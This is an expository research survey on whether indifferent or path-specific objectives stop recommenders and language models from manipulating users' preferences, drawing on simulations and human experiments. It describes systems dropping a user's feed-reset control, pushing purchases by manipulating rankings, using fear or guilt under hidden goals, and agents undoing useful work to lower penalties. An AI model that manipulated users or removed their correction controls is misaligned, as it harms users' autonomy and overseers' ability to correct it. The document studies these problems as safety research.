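Like an agent given a compensating reward, an indifferent recommender has no incentive to preserve a control that lets users correct it. Suppose that maintaining a control for resetting the feed reduces clicks by 0.01 per user, and the recommender can choose whether to show it. If its path-specific objective assumes that a user's tastes will follow a single predicted course, the control is useless in every case the objective counts, so the recommender stops showing it. It would do this even if the user changed her mind for reasons unrelated to the feed.

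Causal indifference suggests a repair. Carey and Everitt treat it as a special case of the path-specific objective, with the human's instruction as the protected variable. The agent prepares for shutdown because its objective counts both the case where someone requests shutdown and the case where no one does. A designer could likewise score a recommender against several sets of tastes the user might develop, with weights that the recommender can't affect. The recommender would then score higher by keeping the reset control, and would still gain nothing by moving the user from one set of tastes to another.

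The problem of managing the news, however, needn't carry over to recommenders. The agent builds its arm because its score is conditional on the button staying up, and the arm changes what that condition implies about the coin. A path-specific objective scores posts against predicted preferences, so it has no such condition for a recommender to exploit.

The comparison between pressing a shutdown button and influencing a person's preferences is limited, because a press either happens or doesn't, and everyone can see which. An engineer can press the button to test whether the machines stop, and she could even build something like Taylor's mechanism. But nobody can hold a person's opinions fixed while she keeps using a chatbot, and her preferences are never clearly uninfluenced, since almost any useful conversation changes them a little.

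An agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button will seldom destroy it by accident, for example by building a factory on top of it, so spare buttons are a sensible precaution. Accidents are much more common with a recommender, because every post it shows acts on people's minds, and their preferences have no backup. Thornley's argument also gives little reassurance here, because it rules out resistance only when resisting would be a detour from the task. When panda posts are the best posts for the task, the recommender can change people's tastes without any detour.

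Ranking safety above the task also works less well for preferences than for shutdown. Many ways of doing a job leave a shutdown button equally intact, so an agent can still choose among them by how well they do the job. But few ways of recommending posts affect a person to exactly the same degree. A recommender that always put avoiding influence first would have to pick whichever posts changed the person least, however bad they were, and would use clicks only to break ties.

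Vigilance is the hardest idea to apply to preference change. In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, the user's values are already settled and manipulation affects only what she asks for, so her request can be judged wrong by those values. If the chatbot also changes her values, shutdown may be better by her old values and another hour of conversation better by her new ones, and the definition of vigilance doesn't specify which values to use.

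The results apply most directly to the controls a platform gives its users, such as an off switch or a button that resets the feed. Using one of these controls is a discrete event, like a shutdown, so a designer can make the system indifferent to whether people use them and separately require it to keep them working. But someone whose tastes the feed has already changed may see no reason to reset it.

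## How influence survives when the incentive is removed

A reset button helps only after a feed has changed someone, so a designer also needs to know how a recommender with an indifferent objective can still change people. Almost anything the system does may change them as a side effect. The posts that suit people best may also change them. Or the model that calculates the score may have learned to use some other variable in place of people's opinions, and the system may then behave as it would have under the original objective.

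### Side effects of doing the task

In the barging example, the path-specific agent left the person alone because pushing them into the river was useful only as a way to open the short path. Suppose instead that there is just enough room to get past, but anyone who runs down the short path knocks the person into the river on the way. The run pays 10 wherever the person stands. (This variation is an illustration and comes from no published source.)

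The path-specific score still assumes that the person stays on the path. In the original example, this made the short path worth nothing. Now the short path scores 10, because the reward no longer depends on the person's position, and the long path still scores 1. The agent therefore runs, and the person ends up in the river every time. The oracle return, which subtracts 11 for the collision, is −1, the same as an ordinary agent would get. Indifference protects the person if they are an obstacle, but this example shows that it doesn't protect them if they stand beside the route.

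Any penalty above 9 for knocking the person into the river makes the agent take the long way round in both versions, whether the collision opens the path or is only a side effect of running along it.

If every post available to a recommender changes people's opinions about something, influence is an unavoidable side effect of showing any of them. A participant in the online discussion that supplied the cats and pandas example raised this case, and added that sufficiently stupid and viral posts could start a vicious cycle of opinion change. A penalty on influence would at least favor the least influential post, but an indifferent objective wouldn't, so the designer would have to change the stock of posts or let the system show nothing.

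Carey discusses a similar case, in which politically motivated creators, not the recommender, lead users into extremism. He thinks a penalty suits a designer who wants the recommender to defend users by suppressing such content. A path-specific objective suits a designer who objects only to manipulation by the system and is happy for users to discover new interests.

### When the best posts also change people

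The side effects of separate posts may partly cancel out, for example if one post makes a user keener on gardening and the next makes her less keen. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where they wouldn't, in which the content a user finds most interesting, given her current view of the world, would also radicalize her. A path-specific recommender would choose that content because it is interesting, and radicalize her anyway. They call this kind of influence an incentivized side effect.

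The altered short path could also be an example, since the fast route is the harmful one, but two routes are too few to distinguish a pattern from a coincidence. A recommender chooses from thousands of posts. If interest and radicalization tend to go together across those posts, selecting for interest also selects for radicalization.

The strength of this effect is easy to estimate in a simple model. Give each post one number for how interesting this user would find it now and another for how far it would push her toward extremism. Measure both in standard deviations from the average post, so that a post chosen at random gives an average push of zero. If the system shows the post that it predicts will be the most interesting of n, then

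expected push = ρ × r × m(n)

Here ρ is the correlation between interest and push, and r is the correlation between the system's predictions of interest and the truth. The last factor, m(n), is how far the highest of n random draws lies above the average, which is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The formula assumes that all the numbers follow bell curves and that the system's mistakes about interest have nothing to do with push. The table uses a modest correlation of ρ = 0.3. (The model is an illustration, not a result from the literature.)

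| Posts compared | Average push, poor predictions (r = 0.5) | Average push, good predictions (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

The average push is in the same direction for every post the system picks, because that direction depends only on the sign of ρ. If pushes add up, 100 posts chosen at random will typically leave the user about 10 units from where she started, in either direction, while 100 posts chosen with good predictions, each from 100 candidates, will move her about 68 units toward extremism.

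The push also grows as the system gets better at its task, whether because it predicts better or because it has more posts to choose from. Indifference was attractive partly because a more capable system could use its extra capability only to do the task better. That is still true here, but doing the task better radicalizes people faster. Similarly, in Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, a more accurate system makes tastes drift faster because it shows users the same topic more often.

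How often the designer measures a user's preferences also matters. Suppose a user is always most interested in posts one unit more extreme than her own view, and each day's posts move her view halfway toward them. If the objective uses her view as measured each morning, she moves half a unit a day and is 5 units from her starting point after ten days. If it always uses her view from the first day, the posts stay one unit from her starting point and she never moves past them, but they suit her less and less. Both choices count as fixed-value baselines, and neither gives the system an incentive to move her.

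Farquhar and colleagues regard incentivized side effects as an important subject for future work and suggest using path-specific agents to study them. These agents have no incentive to control people's preferences, so any systematic influence that remains must come from something else.

### A stand-in for the protected variable

The discussion so far assumes that the system can correctly predict what a user would do if her opinions stayed the same. A real system would have to learn to predict this from records, and Armstrong and Gorman argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) that what it learns might bring the manipulation back.

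They criticize the redesign by Carey and colleagues, which scores a recommender as if users still had their original opinions, with "everything else being equal". Their example is a mobile game in which a matchmaking system picks an opponent for each new player and earns reward when the player spends money. The system can match a newcomer against a stronger player who has an expensive weapon, a trick for which they cite a patent. The newcomer loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference, and buys one. To stop this, the designer has the system predict purchases as if the newcomer's ranking of the weapons hadn't changed.

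The redesign works in Armstrong and Gorman's first version of the example. Newcomers choose between a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword, and they know from the start that the two are equally good. Losing to either sword teaches a newcomer that swords are useful. If she kept her original ranking, she would then buy the cheaper longsword whichever opponent she had met, so the system gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword. But it also has no reason to avoid that opponent, so it could still choose him. Armstrong and Gorman acknowledge that redesigns like this often allow bad policies and remove only part of the incentive toward them.

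The second version replaces the flashy sword with the Flaming Poisoning Raging Mace of Doom, which is as good as the longsword but is used differently. A newcomer who loses to the mace overrates maces afterwards, but also learns something about how to fight with one. Her ranking of the weapons and her skill therefore always change together. The table uses invented prices of 5 for the longsword and 20 for the mace.

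| Opponent's weapon | Newcomer's skill afterward | Newcomer's ranking | In the records? | Predicted spending if ranking drives purchases | Predicted spending if skill drives purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Changed | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Mace | Mace | Original | No | 5 | 20 |

Both explanations of spending fit the records perfectly. Their predictions differ only for a newcomer who learned to use the mace without coming to overrate it, and the redesigned objective depends on the prediction for that newcomer.

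If the system's model attributes purchases to ranking, the mace opponent scores 5, the same as the longsword opponent, and the redesign works. If the model attributes purchases to skill, the mace opponent scores 20 and the system pushes the mace on newcomers as before. Restoring the original ranking has no effect, because the model doesn't use the ranking in its predictions. A model could also give skill a share w of the credit and ranking the rest. Every value of w fits the records equally well, but the mace opponent scores 5 + 15w, so the redesign works only when w is zero.

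Armstrong and Gorman define the substitution so that a system can estimate it from data:

P(hypothetical spending | opponent, original ranking r₀) = P(real spending | opponent, ranking after the match = r₀)

For the mace opponent, the right-hand side is the spending of players who lost to a mace and kept their original ranking. The records contain no such players, so the system has to guess.

Farquhar and colleagues argued that a poor baseline makes a system worse at its task without restoring its incentive to influence people. In the mace example, the baseline is perfectly accurate, since the system knows the newcomer's original ranking. But the system wrongly predicts what she would buy if she still had that ranking, and this error restores the harmful behavior even though the diagram shows no incentive.

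More data might not solve the problem. A larger game could have a few players who learned to use the mace and kept their original ranking, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks without noticing how powerful the weapons are. The system would then base its treatment of every newcomer on this artist. Armstrong and Gorman expect that when ranking and skill carry overlapping information, either the manipulation will continue or the system's behavior will become unpredictable.

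A follow-up, *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* (2021), points out that this analysis assumes an "evidential" counterfactual, which uses the cases where the ranking happens to be the original one. A causal counterfactual is instead about what would happen if something outside the system set the ranking. This should solve the problem in the artist example, because it concerns ordinary newcomers and not the rare people who kept their ranking. But no one can directly restore a newcomer's old ranking, so the system still lacks the records it needs.

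A game company might be able to create those records. It could teach some newcomers to use the mace in a tutorial, without a humiliating defeat, and record what they buy. If they buy longswords, the model can no longer attribute mace purchases to skill. This would be much harder with political opinions, because learning about a subject usually changes what people think of it.

### Replies to the weapon example

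One of the people who proposed the redesign agreed that side effects can remain, especially when the protected variable and the reward are statistically related, but replied that the graphical test is meant to find only an agent's instrumental goals.

The reply is correct about the definition, but whether it answers the criticism depends on why newcomers buy maces. If skill drives purchases, the mace opponent's score of 20 is correct, and the newcomer's inflated opinion of maces is an incentivized side effect. If ranking drives purchases, the score should be only 5. The system then chooses that opponent for money it can get only by changing the newcomer's ranking, so "side effect" is a misleading name for the change. Carey makes a related concession about his Q-learning example. One way of drawing the diagram turns an instrumental goal into a side effect, but he warns that the influence may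 still be "finely-tuned to the agent's objective".

Another participant in the discussion complained that the example doesn't make clear whether the problem is the system's pursuit of purchases or its effect on the newcomer's ranking. The participant also thought the diagram left out other ways the match could lead to a purchase. For example, an opponent might steal everything a newcomer owns, and she would then have to buy replacements.

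This participant proposed treating skill the same way as ranking, so that the system predicts purchases as if neither had changed. If the match affects spending only through those two variables, both opponents then get the same score whatever w is, because the system predicts purchases for the same inexperienced newcomer in each case. This removes the reason to push the mace, but also any reward for choosing an opponent who would teach the newcomer to play well, which a designer might have wanted to keep.

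A newcomer's memory of the defeat, or the time she spends looking at maces in the shop, could also serve as a stand-in and predict purchases as well as skill does. The designer would have to find and neutralize each of these variables, and each time the system would become less able to raise sales. The participant accepted this and observed that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to weaken the system as much as necessary.

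The designer also cannot know when the list is complete. An arrow in a causal diagram can always stand for a chain of variables that nobody has drawn, as the arrow from the match to the purchase originally did when the newcomer's skill was left out. Farquhar and colleagues list this as one of the difficulties of using their method, since it is unclear how to divide real settings into variables.

### What experiments can't measure

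Even if designers found every relevant variable, experiments still couldn't, in general, measure a path-specific score more than one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues take this result from a 2005 theorem by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl. The problem arises when the action changes an intermediate variable that affects the reward through both a route the objective counts and one it ignores. Time spent online is such a variable if it leads directly to more clicks and also changes a user's opinions. To score the action, the designer needs to know how long each user would stay online after the candidate post and after the default post, but for each user she can observe only one of these in an experiment.

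Suppose that the candidate post keeps half of users online for an extra hour, and the neutral default post also keeps half. Anyone who stays becomes angry, and anyone who leaves remains calm. A user gives one more click only if she stays and is calm, so in reality nobody does. The path-specific score gives each user the mood she would have had after the default post. It therefore counts a click for every user who would stay after the candidate post but would have left after the default one. (The example is an illustration.)

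| Who stays online | Experimental result for each post | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| The same users after either post | Half stay | 0 |
| Different users after each post | Half stay | 0.5 |
| Users' responses to the two posts are independent | Half stay | 0.25 |

The experiments give the same result in all three rows, although the correct score may be anything from 0 to 0.5. This difficulty doesn't arise with an objective that looks only one step ahead, because the counted and ignored routes separate at the action, and the designer knows which action she is scoring.

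To get a single number, the designer has to assume something she can't test this way, such as the independence in the last row. Farquhar and colleagues note that milder assumptions sometimes give upper and lower limits instead. Carey suggests using Carroll and colleagues' method of inferring a user's preferences from her choices. This yields the hypothetical clicks only if the assumed rule connecting preferences to choices is right. If the rule is wrong, the recommender may fit the records well and still miscalculate the hypothetical clicks that the objective depends on.

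A penalty on influence has the same difficulty if it compares each user with the person she would otherwise have become. But Carey points out that a designer can avoid this by penalizing the difference between the distributions of opinion under the recommender and under a baseline policy. The designer can measure both by giving different feeds to different groups of users. A path-specific objective has no equally simple substitute, because it needs hypothetical clicks from the same users. However, comparing distributions misses some influence. If a feed turned a thousand left-wing users right-wing and a thousand right-wing users left-wing, the distribution would stay the same and the penalty would be zero.

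## How much influence remains in simulations and in language models

Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences is enough only if those preferences are stable against side effects. A causal diagram can't show whether they are, because that depends on the people themselves. Farquhar and colleagues simulated an unstable case, and a few experiments have measured how much real people's opinions shift while a language model helps them with another task.

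### A recommender without the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's 2020 simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks act as recommenders in 20 separate environments. At each step, a recommender receives a sample of users, picks an article type for each, and earns 1 point per click. Users who click become more loyal, so they appear more often. All users become slightly more interested in whatever they were shown.

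Each recommender gradually learns to predict what its current users will click. Every 10 steps, a separate process compares the recommenders and replaces the worst with copies of the best. This process can reward a recommender for changing people, because one that has made its users more predictable gets more clicks and is then more likely to be copied.

Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used in that comparison by calculating it as if users' preferences had followed a baseline. They tried three baselines: the users' initial preferences, the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and a rule that slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favorite topic at every step. They did not apply a baseline to loyalty because they saw nothing wrong with a recommender earning loyalty through good service.

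The method removed the incentive to influence preferences in a simulation run for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the one based on random recommendations did marginally better. Accuracy didn't suffer meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer.

Users' preferences still drifted. The recommenders kept learning which topics their users liked, and seeing those topics made users like them more. Carroll and colleagues' short-horizon recommender, which also had no incentive to shape later tastes, changed its simulated users' preferences in much the same way.

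Even random recommendations caused some drift, though probably of a different kind. Suppose, for illustration, that a user's interest in cats is 0.6 and her interest in gardening is 0.4, and that a long run of posts adds 1 point in total. Random posts split the point equally, which leaves her at 1.1 and 0.9 and makes her tastes more even. Accurate posts are all about cats, which leaves her at 1.6 and 0.4 and narrows her tastes. Farquhar and colleagues measured drift by cosine distance, which compares the proportions among a user's interests and ignores their overall size. Here the distance is about 0.005 for the random posts and 0.058 for the accurate ones. It shows how far her tastes moved but not whether they broadened or narrowed, which a designer would presumably want to know.

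Farquhar and colleagues didn't say how much drift would be acceptable. They could calculate an oracle return in the barging example, but they declined to for the recommender because designers don't really know what it should do to people's preferences. The simulation can't show how stable real preferences are, because its rules make users like whatever they see.

### Why swapping users led to more drift

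Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had proposed a different remedy for the same simulation, called context swapping, which moves each recommender to a different set of users at every step. A recommender then gains little by making its users more predictable, because another recommender serves them at the next step.

Farquhar and colleagues describe context swapping as a restricted form of their own method, path-specific objectives, with two weaknesses. The rotation eventually brings a recommender back to users it has already influenced, so the incentive to influence them is weaker but still present. The groups of users also drift apart over the course of training, and context swapping compares these diverged groups, whereas a path-specific objective would start each comparison from the users as they are at that moment.

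In the experiment, context swapping reduced the recommenders' influence only at first. Recommenders that faced new users at every step learned slowly, so they showed people their favorite topics less often and changed people less. But the variety of users also acted as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting the quirks of its training data. These recommenders eventually became more accurate, repeated favorite topics more often, and caused more drift.

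A designer who ended the test early would have drawn the wrong conclusion about context swapping. The method weakened the incentive throughout, but drift still increased because the recommenders got better at their task.

### Which experiments with language models test stability

Most experiments on language models and opinions don't test how much influence remains when the objective is indifferent or averse to it. Wei and colleagues rewarded their model prosecutors for changing a juror's mind, so influence was the task. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* rewarded models for users' good ratings, so influencing a user could indirectly increase the reward. Both experiments can show that people's opinions are manipulable, but not whether they are stable.

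To test stability, researchers have to help people with some other task and then check whether their opinions have changed. Writing assistants are convenient for this because the person wants a finished text and the software only has to suggest the next words.

### Writing assistants that lean one way

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences in reply to a discussion post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to suggest a continuation when they stopped typing for about a second and a half. They could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep writing.

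The researchers deliberately slanted the assistant. They used hidden instructions to make the model explain why social media is good for society to 508 people, and why it is bad to 491 people. Judges later found that 86 percent of the model's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. But the researchers did not score the model on what participants came to believe, so in that respect the model resembled an indifferent system whose suggestions happen to lean one way.

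After writing, participants answered a survey. In the control group, 35 percent said social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of those whose assistant had favored it. The effect size was d = 0.22, where d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation. People whose assistant had criticized social media moved the other way, with d = 0.19. If answers followed a bell curve, a d of 0.22 would mean that a random person from the group whose assistant favored social media had a 56 percent chance of being more favorable than a random person from the control group, compared with 50 percent if the assistant had no effect. Both effects are small, but the whole task took about six minutes on average.

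The effect on the texts was larger. People with a favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a matching effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, since the fastest writers followed the assistant most closely. But people who spent four to six minutes on their posts also tended toward the assistant's view, and participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

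Jakesch and colleagues doubt that people were simply persuaded by good arguments. They would have expected arguments to work gradually, but the posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. They suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing. Most participants also didn't notice the slant. Thirty percent of those the assistant disagreed with said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with 10 percent of those it agreed with.

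The assistant's slant explains the change in people's answers much better than the mere presence of an assistant does. Compared with the control group, which had no assistant, the two assisted groups moved in opposite directions by nearly equal amounts. Presence alone would have moved both groups in the same direction.

A more serious limitation is that participants answered the survey shortly after writing, so the experiment can't show how long the change lasted. The researchers also chose a topic on which they expected few people to have firm views, so opinions about abortion or immigration might have moved less.

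The experiment also suggests a problem with using people's memories as a baseline. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for participants' opinions beforehand, because committing to an answer might have affected what they wrote. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had thought before the discussion. The assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14 percent of a standard deviation. If the two measures are comparable, someone who compared participants' present opinions with their remembered ones would have missed about two-thirds of the change. A penalty for changing people's preferences would have the same problem if it relied on their memories of what they used to prefer.

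### Warnings and political topics

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports a larger test. Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about societal issues with an AI assistant. As in the earlier test, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant's suggestions. In a survey afterward, participants' attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position.

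The researchers also warned participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, a news summary of the study, neither warning prevented the shift. The effect was consistent across political topics and participants of all leanings, and it was stronger than the effect of giving people prewritten arguments.

The result on political topics matters because Farquhar and colleagues expected competing pressures to keep political beliefs fairly stable. That protection would be weaker if one assistant favored the same side in everything it helped a person write, and weaker still if millions of people used that assistant.

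The failed warnings also count against relying on disclosure, and they fit Klenk's view that manipulation doesn't have to be covert.

The two experiments show that a system can change people's opinions, including political ones, without being rewarded for doing so. Neither shows that the change harmed anyone, so neither proves that opinions are unstable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. Someone who thinks slightly better of social media after writing about it may be no worse off. Whether such influence is acceptable depends on which direction the system shifts opinions and how many people use it.

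### Where the lean would come from

An assistant can pick up opinions from its training data without anyone intending it. But Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave their model a strong slant to find out what such a model could do, so their effect sizes don't predict how much an ordinary assistant influences its users.

One detail of their method suggests how an assistant with weaker instructions might behave. At first they put a single hidden instruction before the participant's text, but when someone argued strongly for the other side, the model abandoned its assigned opinion and continued in the writer's direction. They had to insert a second instruction near the end of the text to stop this. Left to itself, the model tended to agree with whoever was writing. An assistant like that might not convert anyone, but it could strengthen the view a person already had. A survey that measured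 only average opinion would miss this effect, because people on opposite sides would move in opposite directions.

The same study helps to show what an indifferent objective would change. Participants accepted more suggestions when the assistant shared their opinion. Suppose that a company rewards its assistant for every accepted suggestion. The assistant can then raise its reward by adopting the writer's opinion, or by bringing her around to the opinion it expresses most easily. An indifferent objective would score suggestions by whether she would have accepted them with her original opinion, which removes the reward for converting her. It would leave the reward for agreeing with her in place. (This reasoning extends the study's findings, and nobody has tested it.)

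### Persuasion with and without manipulation

Google DeepMind researchers ran a much larger experiment, but they made influence the task throughout. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, a choice between two fictional investment funds or a choice between two fictional health supplements.

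In both versions of the conversation, the model had a hidden goal of moving the participant toward one option. In one version, its instructions also called for manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, its instructions didn't mention such techniques and prohibited deceiving the participant or inventing misinformation. A control group read cards that favored one option instead of talking to a model.

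The instruction made a large difference to the model's methods. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques when it had been told to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it hadn't. The effect on people's opinions was much less sensitive to the instruction. The table covers participants who initially leaned against the option that the model or the cards favored, and gives the percentage who changed sides. (The percentages are calculated from the results that Akbulut and colleagues report.)

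| Topic | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model with a goal and told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policy and finance, the difference between the two versions of the model was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the policy figures show that removing the instruction to manipulate eliminated about 70 percent of the manipulative replies but only about a fifth of the extra changes of mind. Individual techniques didn't reliably change minds either. Participants were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

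Health was the exception, where the model did no better than the cards unless it was instructed to manipulate. Participants found the model repetitive and unhelpful there, perhaps because of its safety training. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

Conversations also affected what people did. On policy, 34 percent of card readers agreed to sign a petition, compared with 39 percent of those who talked to the model that had only a goal. In the finance task, 52 percent of card readers put some of a small bonus into their chosen strategy, compared with 60 percent of those who talked to that model.

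Under the proposal to judge influence by how it works, a rule that successfully banned manipulative techniques would have made these conversations more honest but left most of the influence in place. Both versions were trying to change the participant's mind, so these results don't measure what an indifferent model would do.

The experiment also suggests that no single number can describe how easily people's opinions change. Akbulut and colleagues compared participants in India with those in each of the other two countries on every topic and outcome, and 22 of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference. A developer who found that British users' opinions about health were stable would know little about how easily Indian users change their opinions about their savings.

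In a side experiment, Akbulut and colleagues had a second language model play the human participant. In the condition closest to a model with no goal of its own, they told Gemini simply to help this simulated person reach a decision, and 1.9 percent of its replies contained a manipulative technique. The share was 22.3 percent when Gemini had a hidden goal and 64.5 percent when they also told it to manipulate. These results are a good reason not to give a model hidden goals. But the figures count techniques, and the writing experiments show that an assistant's suggestions can influence people without anything as obvious as an appeal to fear.

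The comparison also shows that tests on simulated people can be misleading. With the same kinds of instructions, the model used manipulative techniques more than twice as often on simulated participants as on real ones. These counts also depend on an automated judge, which was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but only 57 percent of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases.

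### Adding a goal to the prompt

*CogManip* uses only simulated people. It contains 1,000 scenarios in which someone asks an AI assistant for advice or support, for example about which smartwatch to buy. The assistant and a simulated user take four turns each, and a judge scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, plays both the user and the judge.

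The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 with two sets of added instructions. One set gave the assistant a goal, such as keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent. The other told it to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy. The table shows how DeepSeek-V3.2's scores differed from its scores with the ordinary prompt.

| Strategy | With an added goal | With instructions to respect autonomy |
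|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dependence | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabrication | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Faking authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Making a false concession to lower the user's guard | −0.23 | −0.39 |

The simulated user gave in more often when DeepSeek-V3.2 was given an added goal and less often when the model was told to respect autonomy. However, the autonomy instructions also made some milder strategies, such as feigned neutrality, more common. With GPT-5.4, neither the added goal nor the autonomy instructions made much difference to how well the user resisted. *CogManip* takes this as a sign that stronger alignment training can keep a goal in the prompt from leading to manipulation. That is plausible, but with only two models, the difference between them could have other explanations.

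The published prompt for the main test already gives the model a goal. It describes the assistant as a "dialogue-guiding AI", gives it a hidden target and describes the user's weaknesses. The assistant must also write down its plan for reaching the target before each reply, and the judge reads those notes. The paper treats the drop in fabrication under both sets of instructions as evidence that DeepSeek-V3.2 manipulates people spontaneously. But if the published prompt was the ordinary prompt in that comparison, the model was manipulating people because it had been told to guide them.

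The scores for resistance have a similar problem because they depend partly on an assumption. The simulated user's instructions give it a 30 to 60 percent chance of wavering whenever the assistant targets one of its weaknesses, just as a rule in the recommender simulation made users like whatever they saw. *CogManip* can help a developer compare prompts, but it provides no evidence about the stability of real people's preferences.

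### Testing an indifferent language model

None of these experiments trained a language model on an indifferent objective and then measured its effect on people. Farquhar and colleagues trained an indifferent recommender but simulated its users. The writing experiments had real users, but a prompt gave their assistants a slant, and the assistants weren't trained on any objective that concerned the users' opinions.

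Researchers could combine the two approaches by training one writing assistant on accepted suggestions, another on an estimate of the suggestions that each writer would have accepted with her original opinion, and a third with a penalty for influence. They could then give the assistants to people with an ordinary writing task and compare the participants' opinions afterward. They would not need to build a slant into any assistant, because the experiment would test which slant each kind of training produces.

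Such a study would have to be large. If the ordinary assistant shifted opinions by d = 0.2, as in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, and the indifferent one by half as much, the usual formula gives about 1,570 people per assistant for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than took part in their whole experiment. Without a planted slant, the shifts would probably be smaller, so the groups would have to be larger still. The researchers would also have to ask people's opinions well before the writing task, since memories of earlier opinions can shift along with the opinions themselves.

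## Whether a cost on influence can be set without freezing people or inviting evasion

A designer who wants to train a writing assistant with a penalty for influence has to decide what to compare a writer's opinions with. Her opinions before she started are the obvious choice because a survey can record them, but the penalty then also counts changes the assistant didn't cause. If a friend tells her something about social media and she changes her mind, the penalty rises, and the assistant can lower it by talking her out of what she learned.

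Researchers who study side effects call this interference. Most of their work is on simulated agents that might break things while doing a task, but they have tried several baselines and identified the problems with each.

### Interference and offsetting

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) demonstrates interference in a small simulated world where a conveyor belt carries sushi toward a hungry person. An agent with no penalty leaves the sushi alone, but one that loses reward for departures from the starting state keeps the person from eating it, because eaten sushi would be a departure.

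One repair is to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But this inaction baseline causes offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own useful work. In another of the paper's simulated worlds, the agent's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, notes that this baseline leads an agent to reverse its effects without considering what harm the reversal might do.

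A tutor with an inaction baseline could behave the same way. It would earn its reward when the pupil passed her exam, then confuse her to reduce its penalty.

Turner and colleagues proposed a stepwise baseline, defined as what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. By the next step, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back no longer reduces the penalty. Some effects take time to appear, so the agent also predicts how events would unfold after its action and after inaction, and compares the two.

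The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for helpful offsetting. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) discusses an agent that opens a door and should close it again to save a vase. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) explains that the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door afterward, so it gains nothing by saving the vase.

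The table applies the three baselines to a chatbot that pays a penalty in proportion to the change in a user's opinions. (The cases are illustrations.)

| What happened | Baseline: her initial opinions | Baseline: the chatbot never acted | Baseline: the chatbot skipped its last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend interested her in gardening | Putting her off gardening lowers the penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
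| The chatbot taught her about gardening at her request | Making her forget lowers the penalty | Making her forget lowers the penalty | The chatbot pays once, and making her forget costs extra |
| The chatbot misled her about a vaccine | Correcting her lowers the penalty | Correcting her lowers the penalty | The chatbot pays once, and correcting her costs extra |

The last two rows differ only in what the chatbot would be undoing. A baseline that stops the chatbot from undoing a good lesson also discourages it from correcting a falsehood. The stepwise baseline treats the correction as new influence, so a chatbot that had misled someone would lose reward for correcting them.

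*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* suggests keeping the inaction baseline and using the task reward to identify which effects are part of the task, so that the agent loses reward if it undoes them. It argues that designers can reasonably be expected to say what an agent should achieve, even if they can't list everything it should avoid. That expectation is reasonable for an AI tutor, whose designer has a syllabus. But the designer of a feed would have to list which changes of mind count as success, and she probably chose a penalty to avoid ranking people's preferences.

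*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* argues that a reward large enough to stop an agent from undoing a result (offsetting) may also be large enough to make it pursue that result despite the side effects. If a tutor were rewarded enough for a pupil's enthusiasm for chess to stop it from undoing that enthusiasm, it might also encourage her to play all night. The paper calls offsetting an unsolved problem and asks for a new baseline.

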